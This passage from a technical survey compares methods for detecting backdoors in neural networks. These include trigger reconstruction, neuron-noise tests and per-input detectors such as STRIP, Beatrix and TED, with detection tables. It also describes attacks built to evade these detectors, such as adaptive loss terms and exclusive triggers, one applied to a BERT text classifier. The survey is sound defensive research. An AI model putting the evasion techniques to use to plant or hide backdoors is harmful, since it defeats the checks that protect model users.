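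The outlier test also assumes that most classes are clean. If five of the ten classes in the example had backdoors and needed masks of size 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, the median would fall to 64 and the median absolute deviation would rise to 43. The smallest mask would then have an index of only 0.7. In the traffic-sign experiments, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. All the backdoored classes still had smaller masks than the clean ones, so a defender could have seen the problem by looking at the sizes directly.

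None of these remedies works on exclusive triggers, such as those of the input-aware attack. Searching one pair of classes at a time doesn't help, because two images from the same class still need different triggers. Searching for a separate change for each image doesn't help either, because the search would also succeed on clean models, which can be fooled by small changes designed for a single image, known as adversarial examples. The defender therefore needs something else that the triggers have in common.

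### A shared region of feature space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for it in the network's representations. They trained CIFAR-10 models with six attacks, including warping and input-aware triggers, and examined the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. Most triggered images produced similar activation on those neurons, whatever the rest of the image contained. If a is the representation of an image, the backdoor occupies the region

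H = {a : m · a = m · t}

Here m is a mask that selects some of the activations, t gives the values they must have, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The other activations can take any value.

Their method, FeatureRE, searches for this region and for a way to reach it from the input. A generator network F can change each image differently, under three constraints. The changed images must look similar to the originals, their activations inside the mask must vary little from image to image, and the mask can cover only a small part of the representation, 5% by default. The search then minimises

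ℓ(h((1 − m) · a + m · t), y)

where h is the part of the network after the chosen layer, y is the suspected target label, and t is the average masked activation of the changed images. In other words, the method overwrites the selected activations of clean images with t and tests whether the label changes to y. If this happens more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. The test does not compare classes with one another, so it does not rely on most of them being clean.

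With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE identified 19 of 20 CIFAR-10 models with input-aware triggers and 18 of 20 with warping triggers, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models in each test. It also identified four of five ImageNet models with invisible sample-specific triggers. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than ten images per class and also depended on which layer it used, with the last convolutional layer working best.

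An attacker who controls training can target this method's assumption. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained backdoored models with an extra loss term that made the effect of the backdoor activations depend on the rest of the representation. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. But clean accuracy was also lower, at 87.4% compared with 94.3% for an ordinary fixed-patch attack, and the attack success rate fell from almost 100% to 93.7%.

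### Searching in other spaces

FeatureRE searches for the shared pattern in a layer chosen in advance. UNICORN, a 2023 method from largely the same group, instead learns the space in which to search. It trains a reversible transformation of the image, searches for a mask and pattern in the transformed version, and converts the result back into an image. A change that looks different on every image might become a fixed pattern after the right transformation.

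For this flexibility, UNICORN needs two additional networks for each possible target class, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. If the backdoor works only from one class to another, the defender may need two for each source-target pair, or 180 for ten classes.

Their own method, CEPA, uses only the suspect model. It gives each image x its own change δ_x but requires all the changes to move the representation f(x) by roughly the same vector μ. For each possible target class t, it minimises the average over the clean images of

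−log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ‖f(x + δ_x) − f(x) − μ‖²

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to class t. The first term pushes each image towards the target label, and the second penalises shifts that differ from μ. Changes that merely exploit a clean model's weaknesses should move the representations in many directions. A real backdoor should produce a large common shift with little spread around it, so the defender looks for classes where μ is unusually long or where the ratio of the spread to the length of μ is unusually small.

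Li, Wang and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model for each of four attacks. For the warping attack, the anomaly index at the fifth layer was 7.1 for the length of μ and 4.1 for the ratio. They suggest checking several layers and flagging a model if any index reaches 2, but that rule would have flagged their clean model, which had an index of 2.02 for the ratio at the thirteenth layer. They did not test input-aware triggers, which would have been a harder test than a warp shared by all images. Checking a CIFAR-10 model took about two hours, six times as long as training it.

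CEPA also clearly detected the backdoor, with an index of 46, when an adaptive attack trained the model to vary the shift between poisoned images. But the attack varied the shift in the network's second-to-last layer, while the detector examined the fifth, so the result doesn't show whether CEPA would still detect the backdoor if the attacker varied the shift in every layer the defender might check. The attack was also weak, succeeding 75% of the time even though half the training data was poisoned.

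### Separating ordinary features from the backdoor

BTI-DBF, another method from 2024, starts with the features that the model needs for ordinary images. It looks for a mask m that divides the representation r of a clean image into two parts:

ℓ(h(m · r), y) − ℓ(h((1 − m) · r), y)

Here y is the image's correct label and h is the final classification layer. Minimising this expression selects features that are enough to classify the image correctly and leaves behind features that lead to the wrong answer. If there is a backdoor, its features should be among those left behind. The method then trains a generator to alter images so that the features left behind change as much as possible and the selected features change as little as possible. It doesn't have to search each target class in turn, and each image can have a different trigger.

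*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the mask in the first step can select almost every feature, leaving almost nothing in the second part. In tests on CIFAR-10, the original method detected 19 of 20 models with input-aware triggers but only 7 with warping, 5 with a fixed patch and none with blended noise. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask, λ|m|, raised these counts to 20, 18, 18 and 20, respectively.

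Their own detector, BAN, uses the same penalised mask but also tests the network's parameters. It multiplies each neuron's weights and offset by factors slightly different from 1, choosing the factors that maximise the network's errors on clean images. On CIFAR-10, each factor can add up to 30%. In a clean model, this noise spreads mistakes across many classes. In a backdoored model, it also activates the backdoor's neurons, so many of the mistakes go to the target label. BAN strengthens the effect by keeping only the second part of the representation, then checks whether the predictions concentrate on one class. In a simple four-layer network, 3,607 of 5,000 clean images were assigned the target label when the network had a backdoor, compared with 419 when it did not.

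BAN never reconstructs a trigger, so the triggers don't have to look alike or even be reusable. The backdoor does have to respond to noise differently from the ordinary parts of the network. BAN is also faster than methods that search each class. Checking a CIFAR-10 model took 56 seconds, compared with 298 for FeatureRE. For a 200-class version of ImageNet, BAN took about 19 minutes, while Xu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours.

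A small change in the penalty weight λ can greatly change the mask size. For a CIFAR-10 model, the mask size was 7,898 out of a possible 8,192 at λ = 0.7, but only 597 at λ = 0.8. Xu and colleagues used 0.75 and recommend choosing λ by watching the mask size, which a defender can do without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### Detection rates

Xu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures. The table adds up their results, so each row covers 60 models. The last attack reduces the number of colours in an image in a way that people are unlikely to notice.

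| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, detected | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise, detected | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Image warping, detected | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware, detected | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colours, detected | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean, wrongly flagged | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

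Neural Cleanse missed every input-aware model but found more than half of the warped ones, which fits the fact that a single warp works on any image, while each input-aware trigger works only on its own. It also did better than FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF on the two simplest attacks, without flagging any clean models. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fixed patch leaves a weaker trace in the representations than warping or input-aware triggers do, so methods that look for prominent backdoor features can miss it. A defender who uses one of those three methods should also run Neural Cleanse.

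The comparison comes from BAN's designers, and some of the other methods' results depend heavily on the settings chosen. FeatureRE's default settings did not work even for fixed patches, so BAN's designers relaxed its constraints. UNICORN flagged every model, including the clean ones, with its default settings, and still flagged a third of the clean models after adjustment. On the same type of network, FeatureRE detected 15 of 20 models with input-aware backdoors in the tests by BAN's designers and 19 of 20 in those by its own designers. This matters because a defender with one suspicious model has no set of known backdoors on which to tune the method, though they could create one by training clean and backdoored models for a similar task.

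Xu and colleagues also tried Adaptive-Blend and a second attack designed to make backdoored representations resemble clean ones, with 20 models each.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend | 18 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Source-specific, with sample-specific triggers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse did well on the first attack even though clustering methods had failed on it. Only the training images carry partial triggers. The trained model responds to one complete trigger, which the search can look for. The backdoor was probably also stronger than in the clustering experiments, because the poison rate was 5% instead of 0.3%.

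The second attack combines the two properties that Neural Cleanse handles worst. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN detected none of the 20 models, which Xu and colleagues attribute to backdoor features that lie close to ordinary ones. BTI-DBF and BAN detected all 20, so such attacks are detectable in principle. But neither attack was designed to resist neuron noise. An attacker who knew about BAN could try to train a model whose backdoor does not react to noise, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

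BAN also worked on other datasets. It identified all 20 backdoored traffic-sign models for each of four attacks, while Neural Cleanse found 8 of the 20 with warping triggers and none with input-aware triggers. On both Tiny ImageNet and the 200-class version of ImageNet, BAN found all ten models with warping triggers and all ten with input-aware triggers, and flagged no clean models. These tests used 1% of the training set as clean reference data, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10 and far more for ImageNet. FeatureRE needs only 100 images for CIFAR-10.

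### Stimulating neurons and comparing models

ABS (artificial brain stimulation), a method from 2019, starts by testing individual neurons rather than searching for a shared patch. It raises the activation of one neuron at a time while the model processes clean images. If this makes the model assign the same label to images of different classes, the neuron may belong to a backdoor. ABS then reconstructs a trigger that activates the neuron and checks how often the trigger produces that label.

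ABS thus assumes that a few neurons can produce the attacker's behaviour on any image. This assumption suits a simple trigger better than one the model must match to the image. In tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ABS found 18 of 20 models with a fixed patch, 11 with warping and 3 with input-aware triggers. It flagged none of the clean models, so a detection was informative, but passing the test did not show that a model was clean.

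MNTD detects backdoors by training a classifier on the outputs of other models. The defender trains many small models for the same task as the suspect model, some clean and some with a variety of backdoors, and runs them all on a set of test inputs. A meta-classifier learns from their outputs to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. The defender then runs the suspect model on the same inputs and gives its outputs to the meta-classifier. This requires no access to the suspect model's parameters, so it also suits a customer who can reach the model only through a web service. However, the defender needs enough data and computing power to train all the other models.

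This kind of meta-classifier assumes that an unknown backdoor affects a model's outputs in much the same way as the backdoors used for training, even if its trigger is different. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested one against warping triggers. It identified 16 of 20 backdoored models but also flagged 4 of 20 clean ones, while FeatureRE identified 18 and flagged no clean ones. A defender could add sample-specific backdoors to the training set, but would still have to guess which kinds an attacker might use.

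### Recent work

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a US government research programme in which teams competed to identify backdoored models. Trigger reconstruction was quite effective in some settings, which covered more than half of the programme's datasets. But according to the report, the approach assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, which may not hold for complex or adaptive triggers. It can also perform poorly when several triggers share a target label or when a trigger resembles ordinary data.

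That resemblance can mislead a defender even when the search appears to succeed. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) considers attacks that hide a trigger among the natural features of the source class, so an imprecise search may recover those features instead of the trigger. Researchers had long put less effort into reconstructing the trigger exactly than into finding the target class, partly because an inaccurate copy was often good enough to repair the model. The paper argues that precision matters again with these attacks. It also reports that larger models, higher-resolution images and triggers that cover the whole image make detection harder.

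Triggers with several parts cause similar problems. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, finds that reconstruction worked well at first for single triggers but has significant difficulty with composite ones. The survey also describes DeBackdoor, which searches for triggers using only the model's outputs. A customer without access to the parameters could use such a method, but the search still requires specifying the kind of trigger to look for.

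Some new methods don't reconstruct the trigger but make a similar assumption. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that looks for attacks in network traffic. The method measures how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, then groups samples with similar contributions, on the assumption that trigger features contribute "relatively uniformly" across the poisoned samples. It also needs data that contains the trigger, which a defender with only a model and some clean samples does not have.

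Other researchers have extended the original search to CLIP and similar models, which connect images with text. *InverTune* (2025) searches for a mask and pattern that shift CLIP's representations. According to the paper, this can reproduce triggers spread across the image, as well as global transformations. A single mask and pattern can't copy a warp exactly, but the search might find another pattern that activates the same backdoor, as Neural Cleanse often does.

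*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) checks versions of CLIP that an outside company has adapted to a customer's task. It reduces the data a defender needs to about 1,000 unlabelled images, which need not come from that task. For each class, it searches for a single change to the images that raises the class's score above all the others, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. It then looks for an outlier among the classes. The search covers triggers that spread over the whole image, which a small mask would exclude. But because the same change must work on every image, the method would probably miss a trigger that works on only one image, as Neural Cleanse does.

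## Checking inputs one at a time

A model can pass every test in the previous section and still contain a backdoor. Its user can stop an attack by running a detector that checks each input as it arrives. The detector has to compare the input with clean reference data, or alter the input and check how the model's answer changes, because it examines only one input at a time and can't search for a pattern that many poisoned samples share.

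### Blending and pasting

The method in Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, exploits the fact that a uniform trigger overrides everything else in an image. The detector blends the incoming image with each of N randomly chosen clean images and runs the model on every blend. A clean image should produce blends with many different labels. If the image carries a trigger, nearly all the blends should get the target label. STRIP measures this with entropy. If the model gives a blend the class probabilities p₁ to p_k, the entropy is

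H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With ten classes, H is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class and 3.32 when it assigns equal probability to all ten. STRIP averages H over the blends and rejects the input if the average falls below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, the predictions varied. When the 8 carried the square, the model labeled every blend as a 7. When they set STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean inputs on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it missed less than 1% of triggered inputs overall. STRIP works on large triggers, which Neural Cleanse often misses, and needs only the model's output probabilities.

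SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, designed for triggers confined to one small area, moves the suspected trigger to other images:

1. Use Grad-CAM, a technique for explaining predictions, to find the region that most strongly supports the predicted label.
2. Remove any parts of the region that also support other likely labels, since these probably belong to ordinary objects.
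3. Paste what remains onto clean images and count how many of them get the suspect label.
4. Paste the same shape filled with noise onto the clean images and record the model's confidence.

The last step is needed because a large region can cause errors just by covering the object underneath. The detector rejects an input if its two measurements are outliers compared with those of clean images. In tests on backdoored models and on clean models attacked with specially designed patches, SentiNet caught 96.22% of malicious inputs and accepted 95.36% of clean ones.

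Exclusive triggers defeat both methods. If SentiNet cuts the trigger g(x₁) out of one image and pastes it onto another image x₂, the result is close to B(x₂, g(x₁)), the mismatched combination that the attacker trained the model to classify correctly. Blending has a similar effect, because the mixture has different content from the image the trigger was made for. Input-aware triggers are also scattered across the image, so SentiNet can't find a single region that contains the whole trigger.

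Ma and colleagues tested both methods on 4,000 traffic-sign images, half of which carried triggers. With uniform triggers, STRIP caught 86.7% of the triggered images and SentiNet caught 91.5%. With input-aware triggers, STRIP caught 23.0% and SentiNet caught none. Only 41.9% of the images STRIP flagged carried a trigger, so it also flagged about 32% of the clean images. STRIP was more likely to reject a clean image than a triggered one because the entropy signal had reversed.

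Other tests of STRIP gave different results. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports STRIP's AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Against input-aware triggers, STRIP scored 0.283 with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but 0.944 with a large vision transformer on 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers conclude that STRIP's performance depends partly on the network.

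In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues found that STRIP scored 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on traffic signs against the same type of attack. However, a simple measure of distance between representations scored 0.99 on both datasets, so their version of the attack may have been easy to detect. A defender who tests STRIP on a reproduced attack should first check that mismatched triggers fail.

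A trigger can also evade STRIP without being exclusive to one image. The same warp works on any image, yet STRIP scored only about 0.39 against warping on CIFAR-10 in both studies. Blending mixes the warped image with an unwarped one, which probably hides the small distortions the model responds to. STRIP therefore assumes both that a trigger works on other images and that it still works after being blended with them.

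### Correlations between channels

Ma and colleagues designed a detector, Beatrix, for triggers that can't be moved from one image to another. It leaves the input unchanged and compares the network's representation of that input with those of clean images that have the same predicted label.

A convolutional layer produces n channels, each a grid of activations that shows where in the image the network found a particular feature, such as an edge or a texture. If each grid has m positions, the representation is a matrix v with n rows and m columns. The Gram matrix is

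G = vvᵀ

The entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations. It is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions.

To see why this helps, suppose a layer has two channels and one position. Clean images of a class produce the activations (1, 0) or (0, 1) equally often, while poisoned images always produce (0.5, 0.5). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so comparing averages reveals no difference. But the product of the two channels is 0 for every clean image and 0.25 for every poisoned one. The Gram matrix contains this product, so it separates the groups.

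In general, the average Gram matrix at one position is μμᵀ + S, where μ is the mean of the activations and S is their covariance. Two groups with the same mean can therefore have different average Gram matrices. SCAn assumes that the groups have different means and the same covariance, and both assumptions are false in this example.

Beatrix also computes Gram matrices of higher order:

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

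Here the powers apply to each entry separately. Higher orders give more weight to the positions where the two channels are most active together. Suppose the products at two positions are 3 and 1 for one image, and 2 and 2 for another. Both images have an entry of 4 at order 1, but at order 4 the entries are (3⁴ + 1⁴)^(1/4) = 3.01 and (2⁴ + 2⁴)^(1/4) = 2.38. Ma and colleagues tried up to nine orders and found that four were enough.

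Since G is symmetric, Beatrix keeps only the n(n + 1)/2 entries on and above the diagonal. It joins the entries from all the orders into one long list and then scores each input:

1. For each class, calculate the median of every entry over the clean reference images, along with its median absolute deviation (MAD).
2. Set the normal range of each entry to the median plus or minus 10 times the MAD.
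3. For a new input, use the ranges of the class that the model predicts. An entry inside its range scores 0. An entry s above the upper limit scores (s − max)/max, and one below the lower limit scores (min − s)/min.
4. Average the scores over all the entries.

In practice, the product in the two-channel example would vary a little between clean images. If its median were 0.04 and its MAD 0.002, the normal range would be 0.02 to 0.06. A poisoned image with a product of 0.25 would then score (0.25 − 0.06)/0.06 = 3.2 on that entry.

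To choose a threshold, the defender repeatedly holds out part of the clean reference data, calculates the ranges from the rest and scores the held-out images. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores should reject about 5% of clean inputs. Beatrix scores each entry separately because a few dozen images are not enough to estimate how thousands of entries vary together.

### Finding the infected classes

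Any threshold flags some clean images, so a few flagged inputs in a class don't prove that it is the target of a backdoor. Once a service has processed many inputs, Beatrix can test whether the flagged inputs in each class differ as a group from the rest. It measures the similarity of two representations x and x' with a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x') = exp(−β‖x − x'‖²)

The value is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart. Let P be the flagged inputs that the model assigned to a class and Q the unflagged ones. If A_PP and A_QQ are the average similarities within each group and A_PQ is the average similarity between them, the test statistic is

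R = (1 − λ_P)A_PP + (1 − λ_Q)A_QQ − 2A_PQ

With both λ values at 0, this is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0 if the groups have the same distribution. The λ terms make the test more reliable when one group is small or much larger than the other. Beatrix then uses the same anomaly index as Neural Cleanse to compare R across classes, but with a much stricter cut-off of e², or about 7.4.

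The kernel doesn't require the representations to be normally distributed. Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features in their backdoored models were not normally distributed. When they replaced the kernel test with a distance that assumes normality, the F1 score for finding infected classes on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 15.4%. When they kept the kernel test but replaced the medians with means and variances, the score was 62.5%.

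As with Neural Cleanse, the index depends on most classes being clean. When every class is a target, no class stands out, even though most of the R values are much larger than those of clean classes in an ordinary attack.

### Scores on uniform and input-aware triggers

Ma and colleagues compared Beatrix with seven other methods on traffic signs. The table gives F1 scores, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged items that are infected, and recall is the share of infected items that a method finds.

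| Method | What it judges | Uniform triggers | Input-aware triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 75.4% | 12.4% |
| Activation clustering | Classes | 92.5% | 11.1% |
| SCAn | Classes | 96.2% | 36.9% |
| Beatrix | Classes | 96.8% | 91.1% |
| ABS | Whole models | 87.7% | 32.7% |
| MNTD | Whole models | 85.8% | 69.4% |
| STRIP | Single inputs | 91.9% | 29.7% |
| SentiNet | Single inputs | 93.8% | 0% |
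| SCAn | Single inputs | 91.4% | 75.3% |
| Beatrix | Single inputs | 98.1% | 99.8% |

These F1 scores are comparable only between methods that classify the same thing. The test of whole models used 100 infected models and 100 clean ones, so a method that flagged all of them would score 67%. The test of classes with input-aware triggers contained 43 infected classes and 1,806 clean ones, so flagging everything would score less than 5%. Activation clustering found 74.4% of the infected classes there, but it scored only 11.1% because 94% of the classes it flagged were clean.

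The paper's abstract compares Beatrix's 91.1% with 36.9% for the "state of the art", which is SCAn's score for judging classes. An earlier method, MNTD, scored higher against these triggers, at 69.4%, though on the different task of judging whole models. It found only 55.8% of the infected models, but almost 92% of the models it flagged were infected.

Beatrix also did well against invisible sample-specific triggers on ImageNet, with an F1 score of 98.7% on single inputs, compared with 24.6% for STRIP. It took about 35 microseconds to check a traffic-sign image, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP and 13.58 seconds for SCAn, which has to update its model of the class for every new input.

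### Where Beatrix is weaker

Beatrix needs access to the model's internal activations and some clean reference data. The main tests used 30 images per class, but eight were enough to identify the infected class. The method still worked when up to 5 of the 30 were poisoned, so a defender could use it without being certain that every reference image is clean.

Beatrix did worse on some other triggers and types of data. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, it detected 89.9% of warped images on CIFAR-10 and 77.5% of speech recordings that contained a short burst of noise. In a classifier of toxic comments, it detected 89.8% of texts in which the attacker had replaced some letters with lookalike characters, but only 75.2% when the trigger was a new sentence generated for each text.

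Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by someone who controls training. The attacker adds a loss term, weighted by λ, that penalises differences between the Gram matrices of triggered images and those of clean images from the target class. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
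| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

A λ of 0.5 seems to favor the attacker. It lowers clean accuracy by about three percentage points compared with the weakest penalty, and nearly half of the triggered images get past a Beatrix detector set to 1% false positives. On traffic signs, Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered images at the same settings. Ma and colleagues say that the attack disables Beatrix only when it also ruins the model's accuracy, which is true at λ = 1.

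### Following an input through the layers

Beatrix was designed for triggers that vary between images but work on images from any class. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that is both sample-specific and source-specific. Each trigger works only on its own image, and only if that image belongs to one chosen class. The attacker controls training and uses both kinds of correctly labelled example described earlier: cover samples from other classes (here with their own triggers) and images that carry another image's trigger.

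On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of triggered images from the chosen class. The model correctly classified 93.4% of triggered images from other classes, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 93.7%.

To detect this attack, Mo and colleagues track how an input's representation changes from layer to layer. As with AGPD, the idea is that a triggered aeroplane labelled "cat" starts far from real cats and joins them only in the later layers, whereas a real cat should be near other cats most of the way through. Their detector, TED (topological evolution dynamics), works as follows:

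1. Store the activations of some clean images from every class at each layer.
2. When a new input arrives, sort all the stored images at each layer by their distance from it.
3. Record the rank of the nearest stored image from the class that the model predicts.
4. Compare the resulting list of ranks with the lists for clean images, and reject the input if its list is an outlier.

Suppose the defender stores 20 images from each of ten classes. For a real cat, the nearest stored cat might rank 6th, 2nd, 1st and 1st in four successive layers. For the triggered aeroplane, the ranks might be 48th, 35th, 9th and 1st. TED uses ranks because distances in layers of different sizes are not directly comparable. It identifies outliers with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the lists of ranks from clean inputs vary.

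TED doesn't compare triggered inputs with one another, so their triggers can differ. It assumes that each triggered input is far from the target class in the network's early layers and moves close to it only in later layers.

Mo and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject about 5% of clean images. The table also shows how often each detector flagged triggered images from other classes, on which the backdoor doesn't work.

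| Detector | Attacks caught, CIFAR-10 | Ineffective triggers flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attacks caught, traffic signs | Ineffective triggers flagged, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| SentiNet | 6.8% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| SCAn | 36.5% | 5.0% | 99.5% | 5.0% |
| Beatrix | 90.0% | 46.7% | 100% | 62.6% |
| TED | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 0.9% |

STRIP and SentiNet failed completely. STRIP did no better when Mo and colleagues blended inputs only with images from the attacker's target class, because the triggers were still exclusive.

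Beatrix still caught at least 90% of the attacks on these two datasets and 82.5% on handwritten digits. Mo and colleagues count it as defeated because it also flagged about half of the triggered images from other classes. Rejecting those images would rarely inconvenience ordinary users, who have no reason to submit images with an attacker's trigger. The errors would matter more to a defender who wanted to know which class the backdoor affected.

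TED was slightly worse than Beatrix against the original input-aware attack, with an F1 score of 95.3% on CIFAR-10 compared with 97.2%. Against a source-specific backdoor with a fixed trigger, TED performed about as well as SCAn, and it can check the first input it receives. SCAn becomes reliable only after processing about 50 triggered images, so an intruder could get past a face-recognition system dozens of times before then.

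TED is less precise on text. In a BERT language model that classifies toxic messages, it caught 92.1% and 94.5% of inputs in two attacks that used a trigger word, but it also flagged about 20% of clean messages. TED may also need much more reference data than Beatrix. Tests on faces and on 100 ImageNet classes used 200 images per class, or 20,000 for ImageNet. However, a detector built from ten ImageNet classes caught 93.5% of attacks on ten other classes, with 3.5% false positives.

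Mo and colleagues tried three training penalties meant to make triggered images behave like clean ones in the hidden layers, and TED still caught every attack. These tests used only handwritten digits, and the attacker couldn't optimise the ranks directly because they change in jumps. In another test, the researchers gave some clean images from the source class the target label, so that the triggered images would have similar neighbours. TED caught every attack until this share exceeded 20%, by which point the wrong labels would be easy to notice.

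Some adaptive attacks evade TED. *TED-LaST*, a follow-up from the same group, reports that combining cover samples with a technique called slow release can make triggered and clean samples impossible to tell apart by their neighbours too. *TED++* (2025) also builds on TED and is meant for defenders who can inspect a model but lack the resources to repair it.

### Detectors that need only the predicted label

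Many web services return a label without probabilities, so their customers can't use STRIP, Beatrix or TED. Liu and colleagues designed TeCo for this situation, and it also needs no clean data. It applies 15 common types of image corruption, such as noise, each at five levels of severity. For each type, it records the lowest level at which the model's label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The input's score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

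The method works because a trigger is usually robust to some corruptions and fragile under others, while an ordinary image loses its label at roughly the same severity under most of them. With just five types of corruption, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.49. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Each corrupted version still contains the original image and its own trigger, so the trigger doesn't have to work on any other image.

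Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against seven attacks on five datasets, and its average AUROC was 0.943. Against input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10, TeCo scored 0.905 and STRIP scored 0.283 on the same network. A detector that looks for unusual frequencies in the image scored a perfect 1.000 against those triggers but only 0.566 against warping, where TeCo scored 0.915. TeCo's worst result in any test was 0.682, for a fixed patch on a small vision transformer, so unusual triggers were not always the hardest to detect.

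An AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a defender also has to choose a threshold, and has nothing to base it on without clean data. When Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 1 for every attack and dataset, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly. TeCo is also slow, since one image can require 75 extra runs of the model.

An attacker who controls training can teach the model to respond to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. On CIFAR-10, this reduced TeCo's AUROC against invisible sample-specific triggers from 0.868 to 0.591, close to guessing. The attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only three percentage points, to 89.8%. But on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, TeCo's AUROC against the same attack was still about 0.91.

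### Repainting suspicious regions

TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, introduced in September 2026, tries to remove the trigger so that the user still gets an answer. Like TeCo, it needs only the predicted label and no clean data:

1. Divide the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model.
2. Ignore any region that covers more than 25% of the image, since it probably contains the main object or the background.
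3. Repaint each remaining region separately to match its surroundings, and run the classifier again.
4. If the label changes, mark the region as suspicious.
5. Repaint all the suspicious regions in the original image and use the label of the result.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.94% to 3.77%. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83% because repainting sometimes removes part of the real object. These tests used 3-by-3-pixel triggers, which suit a method that looks for small regions.

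Input-aware triggers were the hardest case for TRIM. It reduced their success rate from 98.12% to 16.34%, compared with 21.60% for the best of three rival methods, and wrongly flagged 5.06% of clean images. Exclusivity protects a trigger from SentiNet but not from TRIM, because TRIM never moves the trigger to another image. Input-aware triggers are hard to remove because a scattered trigger may not fit inside one region, and repainting part of it may leave enough to activate the backdoor. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe a similar problem with two separate triggers, where removing one does not change the label if the other is strong enough.

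Varied triggers also make TRIM less efficient, because they are less likely to match regions it has already tested. TRIM stores a description of every tested region and reuses the result when a similar one appears. On CIFAR-10, only about 10% of regions still needed repainting after 1,000 images. Reusing results matters for detailed images, because repainting one region with an image-generation model takes almost six seconds. A simpler algorithm takes 0.02 seconds and is adequate for small images.

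### Controlling false alarms

A detector that examines every input has to keep its false-positive rate low, and a small reference set may not measure that rate accurately. Xian and colleagues offer a way to set the threshold that works with any detector's score. Let n be the number of clean reference inputs, α the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The defender chooses the threshold so that the share of clean reference scores below it is

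1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Suppose the defender has 1,000 clean inputs and wants to be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is no more than 5%. The square root is 0.043, so the threshold must be higher than 99.3% of the clean scores. With 300 inputs, or 30 for each of ten classes, the square root is 0.078, and the formula can't guarantee a rate below 7.8%. The guarantee also requires future clean inputs to come from the same distribution as the reference data, which could stop being true when a camera goes from summer to winter conditions.

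This guarantee concerns only clean inputs, so it holds for any kind of trigger but does not establish how many triggered inputs the detector will catch. Xian and colleagues combined the guarantee with a score that measures how far an input's representation is from the average clean one, adjusted for how clean representations vary. On traffic signs, the AUROC was 0.99 for input-aware triggers but only 0.71 for a source-specific backdoor.

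Even a 5% false-positive rate may be too high when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector that catches every attack will reject about 500 clean inputs for each triggered one.

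## Testing a language model for hidden triggers

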